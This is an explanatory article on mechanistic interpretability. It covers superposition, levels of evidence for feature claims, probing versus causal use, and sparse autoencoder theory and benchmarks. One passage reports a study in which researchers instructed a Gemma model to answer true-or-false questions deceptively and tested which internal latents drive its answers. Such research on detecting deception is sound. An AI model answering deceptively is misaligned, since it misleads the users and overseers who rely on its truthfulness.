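# Structural and reductive accounts of learned neural network representations

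## What a network's internal representations are, and what a description of them can claim

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers choose the layout of the steps and a training procedure. Training then gradually adjusts the numbers used in the steps, often billions of them, until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Developers therefore know how they trained a network but almost never understand how it does what it has learned to do, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

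A network turns input into output through patterns of intermediate numbers that nobody designed. Researchers call these patterns the network's internal representations, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to describe them and the computations that connect them. A reductive account describes each pattern as a combination of basic units, roughly as a chemist lists the elements in a compound. A structural account describes the relations among patterns, such as which ones lie close together and which form a line or a circle. The field has no agreed standard for when either kind of description is finished. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Many arguments about a particular result are really about how much one can claim from it.

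### Activations, features and superposition

Networks consist of layers, and layers consist of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number that arrives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals alone. Suppose the numbers 2 and 1 arrive at a layer of three neurons whose biases are all zero:

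| Neuron | Weights | Weighted sum | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5, 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| 3 | −1, 1 | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 |

The list (1, 3, 0) is the layer's activation for this input. The activation changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The list is also a point in a space with three axes, one per neuron. A layer in a large language model has thousands of neurons, so its space has thousands of dimensions.

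Early interpretability work read such a list neuron by neuron, in the spirit of the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which takes the single neuron to be the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. This was difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of thing. One neuron might respond to both French text and computer code.

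Researchers therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French", that a researcher claims the network represents in its activations. The feature direction is the vector in activation space along which the network is claimed to encode that property. Most work on language models looks at the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Its entries can be negative as well as positive. Suppose an activation in the stream is (1, 3, 0) and the French direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), a vector of length one. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, so the French feature has strength 3. Suppose a second feature, "the text contains computer code", has the direction (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Its strength is −0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 1. Adding three times the French direction to the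 code direction gives back exactly (1, 3, 0).

After the rotation, neurons 1 and 2 both respond to both features, but the two feature directions are still orthogonal, so each feature can be read without interference from the other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a rotation of this kind to show that polysemantic neurons need not mean that a network has too few dimensions for its features. Rotating the axes can create or remove polysemanticity without changing the angles between feature directions.

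A space of *n* dimensions holds at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more features than a layer has dimensions must let some directions overlap. This is called superposition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces it by noting that a layer has only thousands of dimensions, yet the network seems to represent millions of concepts. Shi and colleagues' survey shows how this can work with three directions in a plane, set at 120 degrees to one another so that any two have an inner product of −½. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and recovers the feature exactly. When two features are active at strength 1, the reading for each is only ½. When all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish that input from one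 with no active features. The scheme works well because features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the three is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about three inputs in ten thousand.

In small, purpose-built networks, researchers can observe this packing directly. In large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), because the polysemantic neurons it would produce also appear in networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Researchers usually estimate unknown feature directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few active units called latents. Each latent is a candidate feature.

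Reading an activation does not change the network. In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation or a weight while the network runs and records the effect on the output. An ablation is an intervention that removes something, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Ablating neuron 2 turns (1, 3, 0) into (1, 0, 0). Ablating the French direction subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and leaves (−0.8, 0.6, 0). If the network computes the score of "le" as the next word with the weights (0.5, 1, 0), ablating the French direction lowers that score from 3.5 to 0.2, an effect of 3.3.

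### Units and relations

A reductive account describes the example as three parts French and one part code. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the idea that features are the fundamental components of a network as a core, if not universal, working assumption of the field. Reductive accounts are attractive partly because once a unit has a name, a researcher can look for it in new texts, ablate it or strengthen it.

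A structural account describes how many activations are arranged relative to one another. In the framework of *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025), distances, angles and clusters among activations correspond to relations of meaning among the inputs. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) reports that number concepts take the form of structured geometric relations. *Capsule Lens* (2026) lists further cases, including circles for the days of the week and the months of the year, though it warns that the broad hypotheses in this area rest on "suggestive yet partial evidence". Distances have one clear advantage over coordinates, because rotating the whole space can change every number in an activation but leaves the distances between activations the same.

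Critics object that a bare list of units discards the relations among them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) considers five features, some belonging to a hand game and the rest to a coin. The hand-game features share one subspace, and the coin features share another that is perpendicular to it. A method that only extracts features returns five vectors. The angles among those vectors still contain the grouping, so the grouping is lost when a researcher treats the vectors as independent.

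A shape in the activations may be composed of simpler features. Shi and colleagues note that a circle can arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features, and they consider the interpretation of the weekday circle contested. In such a case, the structural and reductive accounts both fit the same activations, and only further evidence, such as what later layers do with the circle, could favour one of them.

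### What "complete" can mean

Researchers who call a description complete may mean any of four things, and a description can be complete in one of these senses but not the others.

A researcher may claim that a description lists every unit. But nobody knows how many features a large network has, and the researcher chooses the size of an SAE's dictionary (the set of vectors it learns). The developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, acknowledge that an SAE with thirty million latents would not show that there are thirty million features.

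Or the claim may be that the description rebuilds all the variance in the activations. In the running example, the French part alone, (1.8, 2.4, 0), has a squared length of 9, against 10 for the whole activation, so one unit captures 90 per cent of it. But a description can explain much of the variance and still find almost none of the right units. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on synthetic data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary.

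Reproducing all the network's behaviour is a different standard, and the missing 10 per cent can matter a great deal to it. Suppose a later neuron has the weights (−0.8, 0.6, 1). Its weighted sum is 1 on the full activation but 0 on the French part alone, so the whole signal came from the discarded 10 per cent. A replacement can also match the network's behaviour while describing its computation only partly. Ameisen and colleagues replaced parts of a language model with transcoders, sparse stand-ins that imitate a computation, and added error terms for whatever the transcoders failed to capture. Because of these terms, the replacement matches the original exactly on a given prompt.

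Finally, a description may account for all the weights, which are the same for every input, whereas activations exist only for inputs that somebody has tried. Bushnaq and colleagues split about 28 million weights of a four-layer language model into 38,912 simple components. On any given input, their method labels most components as unimportant, meaning that removing any combination of them should barely change the output. A deliberate search still found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. A description that covers every weight can therefore be wrong about which components matter on a given input.

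### Six levels of claim, with one feature

Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, L1 to L6, of how strong a claim the evidence supports about a single feature, which is a separate question from coverage. For example, the feature "the text is in French" could have the value 1 for French texts and 0 for all others, in a test set where 20 per cent of the texts are French.

The weakest claim, representation (L1), is that the activations statistically encode the feature. This requires some decoder, meaning any procedure that computes the feature's value from the activation, to be more accurate than a guess that ignores the activation. For example, if a feature is 1 in 20% of texts and 0 in the rest, always guessing 0.2 gives a mean squared error of 0.16. A decoder that reaches 0.12 on new texts removes a quarter of that error, which is enough to support L1.

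Accessibility (L2) requires that a decoder of a stated type can read the feature accurately. If the decoder is linear (a weighted sum plus a constant) and the tolerance is 5 per cent of the variance, the error must be no more than 0.008. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a weighted sum whose weights they fit to labelled examples. A linear probe can fail even when a nonlinear decoder would succeed. Shi and colleagues describe two features that share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder reads both almost perfectly, but no linear decoder explains more than half the variance of either. A successful probe needs a control, because many properties of the input are readable even in untrained networks with random weights.

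For identification (L3), the researcher must recover the direction itself, up to order, sign and scale. A readout can be accurate without meeting this requirement. If the third neuron is zero in every text collected, the readouts (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 5) give the same values on all of those texts, even though they imply different French directions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, using sentiment and topic as their example, that no one can test whether two concepts vary independently without observing cases where one changes and the other does not. For French, the researcher needs texts in which the language varies while subject, style and source stay the same. The researcher also needs a proof, or a trial on data with known directions, to show that the method finds the right vector.

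Functional substitution (L4) is the claim that the network behaves as before when a reconstruction replaces the activation. To test this, the researcher rebuilds the activations using the whole dictionary, in which the French latent is one entry. The researcher then feeds them to the later layers and checks whether the predictions remain as good, on French texts among others. A pass supports the dictionary as a set but gives rather little evidence about any one latent in it.

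Showing causal deployment (L5) requires intervening on the feature. Removing the French direction should make the network worse at continuing French, and adding it to an English text should push the output towards French. Random directions of the same size should do neither, and the effect should follow the pathway that the account specifies. The size of the effect also matters. In work that the survey reviews, Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating a single neuron that detects French text raised the prediction loss, a measure of error, by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. A neuron in the larger model can therefore detect French very well and still contribute very little to its predictions. Even a large effect is limited evidence. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. An intervention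 that induces refusal shows that changing the targeted part of the network changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this part is *the* refusal mechanism.

The highest level is mechanistic faithfulness (L6), where the account predicts the results of changes that weren't used to build it, both inside the network and in its output. For example, before running the test, researchers might predict that doubling the French strength in a text that switches to Spanish halfway will raise the score of "le" by a stated amount and activate a named latent three layers later. Joshi and colleagues doubt that current work often reaches this level. They argue that claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt under an intervention nobody performed remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

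Shi and colleagues do not intend each level to imply the ones before it. A substitute can preserve behaviour while computing it differently, which meets L4 but not L6. Steering along a direction can succeed even when that direction is only one of several structures behind the behaviour, as Barez and colleagues caution about refusal. Successful steering is therefore causal evidence, but it does not show that the direction is unique. A paper that reports a "French feature" may be making any of six claims, and the tests it describes are the best guide to which one.

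### Decodable information and used information

People most often confuse reading a feature with showing that the network uses it. For example, French is readable in the activation at strength 3, but it doesn't affect the later neuron with the weights (−0.8, 0.6, 1). Ablating the French direction leaves that neuron's weighted sum unchanged at 1.

Language models show the same pattern. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a model gives the wrong answer. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer on 74 per cent of those trials, about 37 times the chance rate.

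In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared how well latents align with a probe and how much they affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used an existing linear probe for truth. They ranked the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) twice, first by how closely each latent's vector aligns with the probe and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to that latent. The top hundred in each ranking shared 12 latents, where chance would give fewer than one. Ablating latents near the top of both rankings flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on the number removed. Ablating latents that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 per cent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 per cent.

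The contrast was smaller when the researchers derived the rankings from one half of the statements and tested on the other half: the shared latents flipped 12 per cent and the probe-only latents 8.5 per cent. The stronger effect of the shared latents is also not very surprising, because a ranking by sensitivity selects latents that move the answer. The small overlap between the rankings is more informative, because it means the weights of an accurate probe are a poor guide to what the model relies on.

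Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked the gap between reading a variable and steering with it through training, using six sizes of the open Pythia language models at eight stages each. At every size, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest stage. Pushing the activation along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. Xun used the simplest kind of push, along one direction at one place in the network, and accepts that the null results do not show steering to be impossible. They are still evidence against assuming that a direction that works for reading a variable also works for steering.

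Neuroscientists faced this problem first. Around 1970, some proposed that single cells, such as those that respond to faces, explain how the brain represents objects. Researchers later turned to population codes, in which many cells carry information jointly, and then to how population activity changes over time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) see the study of artificial networks repeating this path, from units that respond to recognisable objects towards features, circuits and population geometry. They draw five principles from the parallel and also warn that every inference depends on how the researcher measured.

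Researchers should treat their choice of what to explain, whether a neuron, a feature or a whole population, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still decode task variables from population activity after excluding the individually selective neurons, so a search for selective cells would have missed much of the organisation. Researchers should also distinguish the information a network represents from the information its computation uses. Experimenters can decode an object's category across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise.

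Hu and colleagues then distinguish causal relevance from causal role, with evidence that bears on every ablation. Suddenly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but permanent damage to the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden intervention destabilizes downstream circuits, so its large effect is weak evidence of what the region itself does. In artificial networks, ablation can instead understate a component's effect. When researchers ablate an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, later components partly compensate, so the measured effect is too small. To determine a part's role, a researcher has to specify in advance what operation it performs and which downstream quantities should change.

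The fourth principle concerns how roles fit together. In mice preparing a movement, activity in a motor region recovered quickly after experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, but did not recover by the end of the delay when they silenced both. Either half can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, and studying one half alone could not have revealed this organisation. The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and, if necessary, to change the object of explanation. For example, individual latents can differ between separately trained SAEs while the subspaces they occupy recur, a finding about units that points towards a structural account.

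Any proposed description of a trained network raises four questions. The first is whether it is complete, and in which sense. The second is whether its units are basic or whether another run of the same method would divide the activations differently. The third is whether the network uses the structure described. Researchers investigate this with interventions and with causal abstraction, which compares the network with a simple algorithm under matching changes to both. The fourth is what the structure represents, if the network does use it. Philosophers' theories of content give competing answers, and an accurate probe does not show which is correct.

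## Splitting activations into basic units with a sparse dictionary

A reductive account needs a list of units, and researchers usually obtain one by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the network's activations.

### The procedure

The researcher first runs the network on a large body of text and records one layer's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) used layer 12 activations from the language model Pythia-160M on 512 million tokens. Each activation is a list of 768 numbers, and their dictionary had 4,096 latents.

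The SAE's encoder then computes one reading per latent. It subtracts a fixed centre *c* from the activation *x*, multiplies the result by a matrix *W* and adds a bias *b*. An activation function σ sets most of the readings to zero, and the numbers that survive are the strengths *z* of the active latents. The decoder multiplies each strength by that latent's vector, which is a column of the dictionary *D*, and adds up the results:

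z = σ(W(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following quantity small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. Researchers usually fix the length of each dictionary vector at one. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling every vector.

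The earlier example had the activation (1, 3, 0), a French direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a computer-code direction (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Adding two more latents, "question" with the vector (0, 0, 1) and "formal" with the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8), gives four latents in three dimensions. If the centre is zero and the encoder uses the same vectors as the decoder, the readings for French, code, question and formal are 3, 1, 0 and 0.6. Nothing in this text is formal, so the 0.6 is interference, caused by the overlap of the "formal" vector with the French and code vectors. The activation function determines what happens to this interference.

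| Activation function | Strengths (French, computer code, question, formal) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Loss with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 3, 1, 0, 0.6 | (1.36, 3, 0.48) | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| ReLU, bias −0.8 | 2.2, 0.2, 0, 0 | (1.16, 1.88, 0) | 1.28 | 1.52 |
| TopK, K = 2 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | (1, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 (no penalty) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.8 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | (1, 3, 0) | 0 | 0.40 |

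### What the activation function, sparsity and width change

A ReLU with a negative bias removes the interference but also subtracts 0.8 from every true strength. The sparsity penalty also pulls strengths towards zero, which Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) call activation shrinkage in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. TopK keeps the K largest readings at full value and needs no penalty, but it uses the same number of latents for every input, however simple or complicated. In the example, K = 1 would lose the computer-code feature and K = 3 would let the interference back in. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and leaves readings above it unchanged. Because the output jumps at the threshold, ordinary gradients provide no useful training signal there, so training has to use an approximation.

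All three functions discard negative readings. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable because the opposite of a feature would often be an unrelated or contradictory concept. Nelson and colleagues disagree, pointing out that one-sided SAEs often use two latents to represent a direction and its opposite. They instead use AbsTopK, which keeps the K readings with the largest absolute values.

Allowing more active latents improves the reconstruction. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, trained TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. Increasing K, the number of active latents, from 20 to 50 raised the explained variance from 80 to 89 per cent. Widening the dictionary also helped, but less in their tests. On the same model, the published Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents explained 72 per cent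 of the variance, and the one with about 65,000 explained 76 per cent. A wider dictionary can also split one feature among several latents, so better reconstruction does not by itself make the units better.

### Recovering more features than there are dimensions

Three numbers generally do not determine four strengths, because three equations in four unknowns leave infinitely many solutions. Requiring the strengths to be sparse rules out most of these solutions.

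The smallest case is the pair of features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues write its activation as the single number h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. A decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). It makes a mistake only when both features are on, because they then cancel and it reports neither. This happens with probability p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), so the share of variance that the decoder explains is

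R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.99 when *p* is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder stays at one half for every *p*, because half of the variation in h comes from the other feature and a linear decoder can only rescale h, which cannot separate the two. A decoder with a ReLU still has a lower error when the features share the dimension. At *p* = 0.01 its total squared error is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for storing the first feature perfectly and always reading the second as zero.

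Recovery can still fail even though the three directions at 120 degrees are as far apart as a plane allows. When the three features are equally active, they cancel to zero at any strength, so the error has no upper limit. Checking the features in pairs would not reveal this failure, because it takes all three to produce it. A guarantee of recovery therefore has to cover every combination of features that can occur.

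Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, provides such a guarantee through the restricted isometry property. A dictionary has this property at level K if, for every list of strengths with at most K nonzero entries, the squared length of the resulting activation is close to the squared length of the list. Suppose a dictionary has the property at level 2K, and two different lists, each with at most K nonzero entries, gave the same activation. Their difference would have at least one and at most 2K nonzero entries but would produce an activation of length zero, which the property rules out. Each activation therefore comes from at most one list with K or fewer nonzero entries.

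How many dimensions recovery takes depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues set two results side by side, both for inputs with at most *k* active features out of *d*:

- Garg and colleagues studied a single linear map that must read every feature to within a fixed error on every such input. The width it needs grows almost as k², with a further factor logarithmic in *d*. Their lower bound holds for errors below ½ and for *k* between 2 and the order of log *d*.
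- Candès and colleagues studied sparse optimisation, which searches afresh on each input for the strengths with the smallest total size that reproduce the activation. With a suitable dictionary, a width proportional to k log(d/k) is enough for exact recovery.

Going from 10 active features to 40 therefore multiplies the necessary width by about sixteen for the linear map and by about four for sparse optimisation, ignoring logarithms. The linear map's requirement grows with the square of the number of active features, *k*, because feature directions overlap. Each active feature adds an error to a reading in proportion to its overlap with that reading's direction, so *k* features can add an error of *k* times the largest overlap. When directions greatly outnumber the *m* dimensions, the largest overlap is at least about 1/√m, so keeping the error small requires a width of the order of k². This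 argument covers only decoders that read along the feature directions themselves, but the lower bound of Garg and colleagues covers every linear map.

An SAE's encoder belongs to neither class. It applies one linear map and then a simple function to the result, so the guarantees for sparse optimisation do not cover it. Nelson and colleagues tested the effect of this on synthetic data built from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. They trained several AbsTopK SAEs, matched up their latents and measured the overlap between the sets of active latents in any two SAEs. The overlap was 49 per cent with the ordinary encoder, but 91 per cent when a step-by-step sparse solver computed the strengths from the same dictionaries, so much of the disagreement came from the encoder rather than the dictionary. An encoder with five steps, together with a penalty on overlapping vectors, raised the figure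 to nearly 100 per cent. On real Pythia activations, however, the extra steps cut the overlap from 53 to 38 per cent, even though the reconstruction improved. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training.

### Identifying directions that nobody knows

Results such as those of Garg and Candès assume that the decoder's designer knows the feature directions. For a trained network, the researcher has only activations and must find the directions as well. Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that these directions are correct. Suppose a dictionary in two dimensions contains the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (0.6, 0.8) equals the third vector, but it also equals 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. An SAE that may use two latents at a time can reconstruct the activation exactly either way.

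Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs inputs just as accurately but activates different latents on a nonzero share of them. Two training runs could therefore learn identical dictionaries but activate different latents on the same text.

Another negative theorem concerns feature strengths. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves for the best possible SAE in a simplified setting. The encoder and decoder share their weights, there are no biases and no sparsity penalty, and the overlapping feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. One optimal solution uses exactly the true directions, but even this SAE can misread the strengths. In one of the paper's examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other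 two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. The activation is therefore (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE reads the strengths as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It reconstructs the activation exactly, but it ranks the strongest feature second and misses the third entirely. No decoder could reliably recover the true strengths from this activation alone, because strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 along the second dimension produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0.

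With the three directions at 120 degrees, strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 come out as 0.3, 0 and 0. The errors disappear in the limit where features are so rare that almost no active input has more than one. Cui and colleagues also prove that the optimal solution is unique in that limit if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. A researcher cannot match the two numbers without knowing how many features there are.

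*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) extends the negative results to transcoders and other relatives of the SAE. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, it treats training as a piecewise biconvex problem, which roughly means that within each region the loss is convex in either of two groups of variables when the other is fixed, but not in both together. The analysis identifies cases where the training objective does not determine a unique dictionary, and it traces some known defects, such as latents that never activate, to the objective itself.

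Theorems that prove the true features can be identified rely on stronger assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that every activation is a sum of a few features with non-negative strengths. Their algorithm adjusts each latent's bias throughout training so that the latent fires rarely but does not stop firing. They prove that it recovers all the true features when the data come from their statistical model and meet further technical conditions, and they describe this as the first such guarantee for an SAE training algorithm. They also tested a practical variant on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The true features of these models are unknown, so the experiments could measure reconstruction, sparsity and consistency between runs, but not whether the algorithm recovered the true features.

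Shi and colleagues mention another method, due to Liu, which recovers directions from a function that the researcher can query at chosen inputs. Choosing the inputs gives this method a considerable advantage over an SAE, which learns only from the activations in its sample.

Nelson and colleagues set a more modest target that researchers can check on real networks: two SAEs trained independently on the same distribution should end up with nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same strengths, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that this happens under four conditions:

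- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every activation to within a small error.
- The restricted isometry property holds for the combinations of latents that occur in the data, taken two at a time. Checking every conceivable combination would be infeasible.
- The combinations vary enough that no two latents always appear together.
- Within each combination, the strengths vary independently enough to fill out a region and not just a line or a surface.

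The differences between the two SAEs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. Real SAEs are some way from zero error. On Pythia-160M, the squared error was about 0.15 to 0.18 for activations scaled to length one. The theorem also covers only agreement between runs, and both runs can find the same units even if those units are not the network's own.

### Representational atoms

Most of this work assumes that features exist and studies how to find them. Hu and colleagues first define a basic unit, which they call an atom, and then test whether neurons and latents fit the definition. A set of vectors is the atom set of a collection of activations if every activation is a weighted sum of at most K of the vectors, and any two different vectors in the set are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product no larger than some small ε.

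In this definition, Hu and colleagues replace the ordinary inner product xᵀy with the atomic inner product xᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹y, where *D* is the matrix whose columns are the atoms. If an engineer multiplied every activation in a layer by an invertible matrix and built the inverse into the next layer, the network's outputs would stay the same, but the ordinary angles between activations would change. Hu and colleagues conclude that ordinary angles depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The engineer's change does not affect the atomic inner product, because the atoms change together with the activations.

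The paper also tests the idea on data, estimating the matrix in the middle from 100,000 activations per layer. In the ordinary geometry, the angles between activations of randomly chosen entities consistently differ from 90 degrees because the activations share a dominant direction. In the atomic geometry, these angles are centred close to 90 degrees, while semantically related entities still stand out as similar.

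The atomic inner product also makes the third requirement, near-perpendicularity, easier to meet. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an ordinary inner product of 0.6. If they are the only two atoms in a plane, their atomic inner product is 0, as it would be for any two linearly independent vectors. The requirement therefore constrains the atoms only if they outnumber the dimensions.

How nearly perpendicular the atoms must be depends on how many of them combine. Let the coherence μ be the largest inner product, ignoring sign, between two different atoms of length one. Hu and colleagues carry over a classical result from compressed sensing: if

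μ < 1/(2K − 1)

then an activation has only one decomposition into K or fewer atoms, and minimising the total size of the strengths finds it. The limit is 0.2 when K is 3 and about 0.01 when K is 50. The proof again takes the difference between two supposed decompositions, which has at most 2K terms. The squared length of the activation it produces is at least 1 − (2K − 1)μ times its own squared length. Under the condition this factor is positive, so the difference cannot cancel to nothing. The three directions at 120 degrees have a coherence of ½. They pass for K = 1, where the limit is 1, and fail for K = 2, where it is ⅓.

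Hu and colleagues argue that a unit can have a single meaning only if it meets this kind of condition, since otherwise another combination could take its place. They accept that meeting the condition is not enough, because a perfectly distinguishable unit may still mark a distinction that no human would recognise.

### Scoring the candidates

Large dictionaries often cannot satisfy the strict condition. Hu and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have about 221,000 vectors in 2,304 dimensions. Their coherence is at least 0.0207 by the Welch bound, a lower limit on the overlap between that many vectors, so no dictionary of that size can meet the condition once K reaches 25.

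They therefore score candidates on a sliding scale. Fidelity is the share of variance that the units explain. Stability is the largest fraction *q* for which the condition still holds after excluding the worst 1 − *q* of the pairs and the least sparse 1 − *q* of the activations. Ideal atoms score 100 per cent on both. With 221,000 atoms, a stability of 99.78 per cent still excludes about 54 million pairs, and the uniqueness theorem does not cover activations that combine the atoms in those pairs.

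To determine which kind of SAE could detect atoms, Hu and colleagues then prove a theorem about activation functions with thresholds. Suppose three atoms are active at strength 1 and the coherence is 0.1. An inactive atom can pick up interference of at most 0.3, while an active one reads at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so any threshold between 0.3 and 0.8 separates them. At a coherence of 0.2, both numbers are 0.6 and no threshold is guaranteed to work. The uniqueness condition stops holding at the same coherence. Separation can also fail if the strengths vary too much. At a coherence of 0.1, an atom with strength 0.5 beside two of strength 1 may read as low as 0.3. The full theorem allows negative strengths and uses one threshold for each sign. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, had proved a version with a single positive threshold.

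The "identifiability" theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It takes the atoms as given and builds them into the encoder and decoder, so it shows that a suitable SAE exists, not that training would find it. It also states that the SAE rebuilds each activation exactly, but the printed proof establishes only which atoms are active and with what sign. If two active atoms of strength 1 have an inner product of 0.1, the encoder computes 1.1 for each, and the threshold doesn't correct the error. The proof also sets every atom's inner product with itself to 1. When atoms outnumber dimensions, these self-products average the number of dimensions divided by the number of atoms, about 0.01 for Gemma 2 2B, so the atoms need rescaling before the argument applies.

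Hu and colleagues also call ReLU theoretically insufficient because it lacks a threshold. This criticism is fair for the ReLU SAE they define, which has no bias. A negative bias would supply a threshold but would also shrink the strengths.

They built BiJumpReLU, which learns a positive and a negative threshold for each latent, and tested it on eight combinations of model and dataset, covering four language models and two image generators. The table gives their percentage averages over six layers for two Gemma models on Wikipedia text.

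| Units | Gemma 2 2B: fidelity | Gemma 2 2B: stability | Gemma 2 9B: fidelity | Gemma 2 9B: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, smaller | 72.2 | 67.9 | 65.6 | 91.9 |
| Gemma Scope, larger | 75.5 | 67.4 | 70.8 | 89.0 |
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 | 74.3 | 89.5 |
| TopK, K = 50 | 88.7 | 39.3 | 87.4 | 49.3 |
| AbsTopK, K = 50 | 88.1 | 39.1 | 87.7 | 48.1 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 97.9 |
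| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 | 96.8 | 99.8 |

BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both scores in all eight combinations. Its advantage over JumpReLU is small here but much larger on the image generator FLUX.2, where JumpReLU's stability fell to 64 per cent and BiJumpReLU's stayed at 98 per cent. BiJumpReLU's weakest result was 86 per cent fidelity on Stable Diffusion, another image generator, with a wide margin of error.

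Hu and colleagues also scored neurons in a separate test on about 20,000 named entities. Neurons have high fidelity, because the network's activations are expressed in terms of them, but low stability. The published dictionaries Gemma Scope and Llama Scope were generally more stable and less faithful than neurons. Comparing these dictionaries with Hu and colleagues' own SAEs is not entirely fair, because the dictionaries were trained on general text and have at most 131,000 latents, while the SAEs have over 210,000 and were trained on the kind of data used for scoring.

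The stability score also depends heavily on how many latents are active, whatever their vectors look like. In a TopK SAE with K = 50, a pair of vectors passes only if their inner product is below 1/99. About 37 per cent of pairs of random directions in 2,304 dimensions would pass, close to the 39 per cent that TopK scored on Gemma 2 2B. With K = 20, TopK's stability rose to 85 per cent, and random directions would reach about 78 per cent. TopK's low scores therefore come mostly from setting K to 50. By the same arithmetic, random directions would match BiJumpReLU's 99.8 per cent if almost no activation used more than eight of them. They would reconstruct the activations very poorly, though, so high stability is informative only alongside high fidelity, which BiJumpReLU also achieves.

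### Atoms and human concepts

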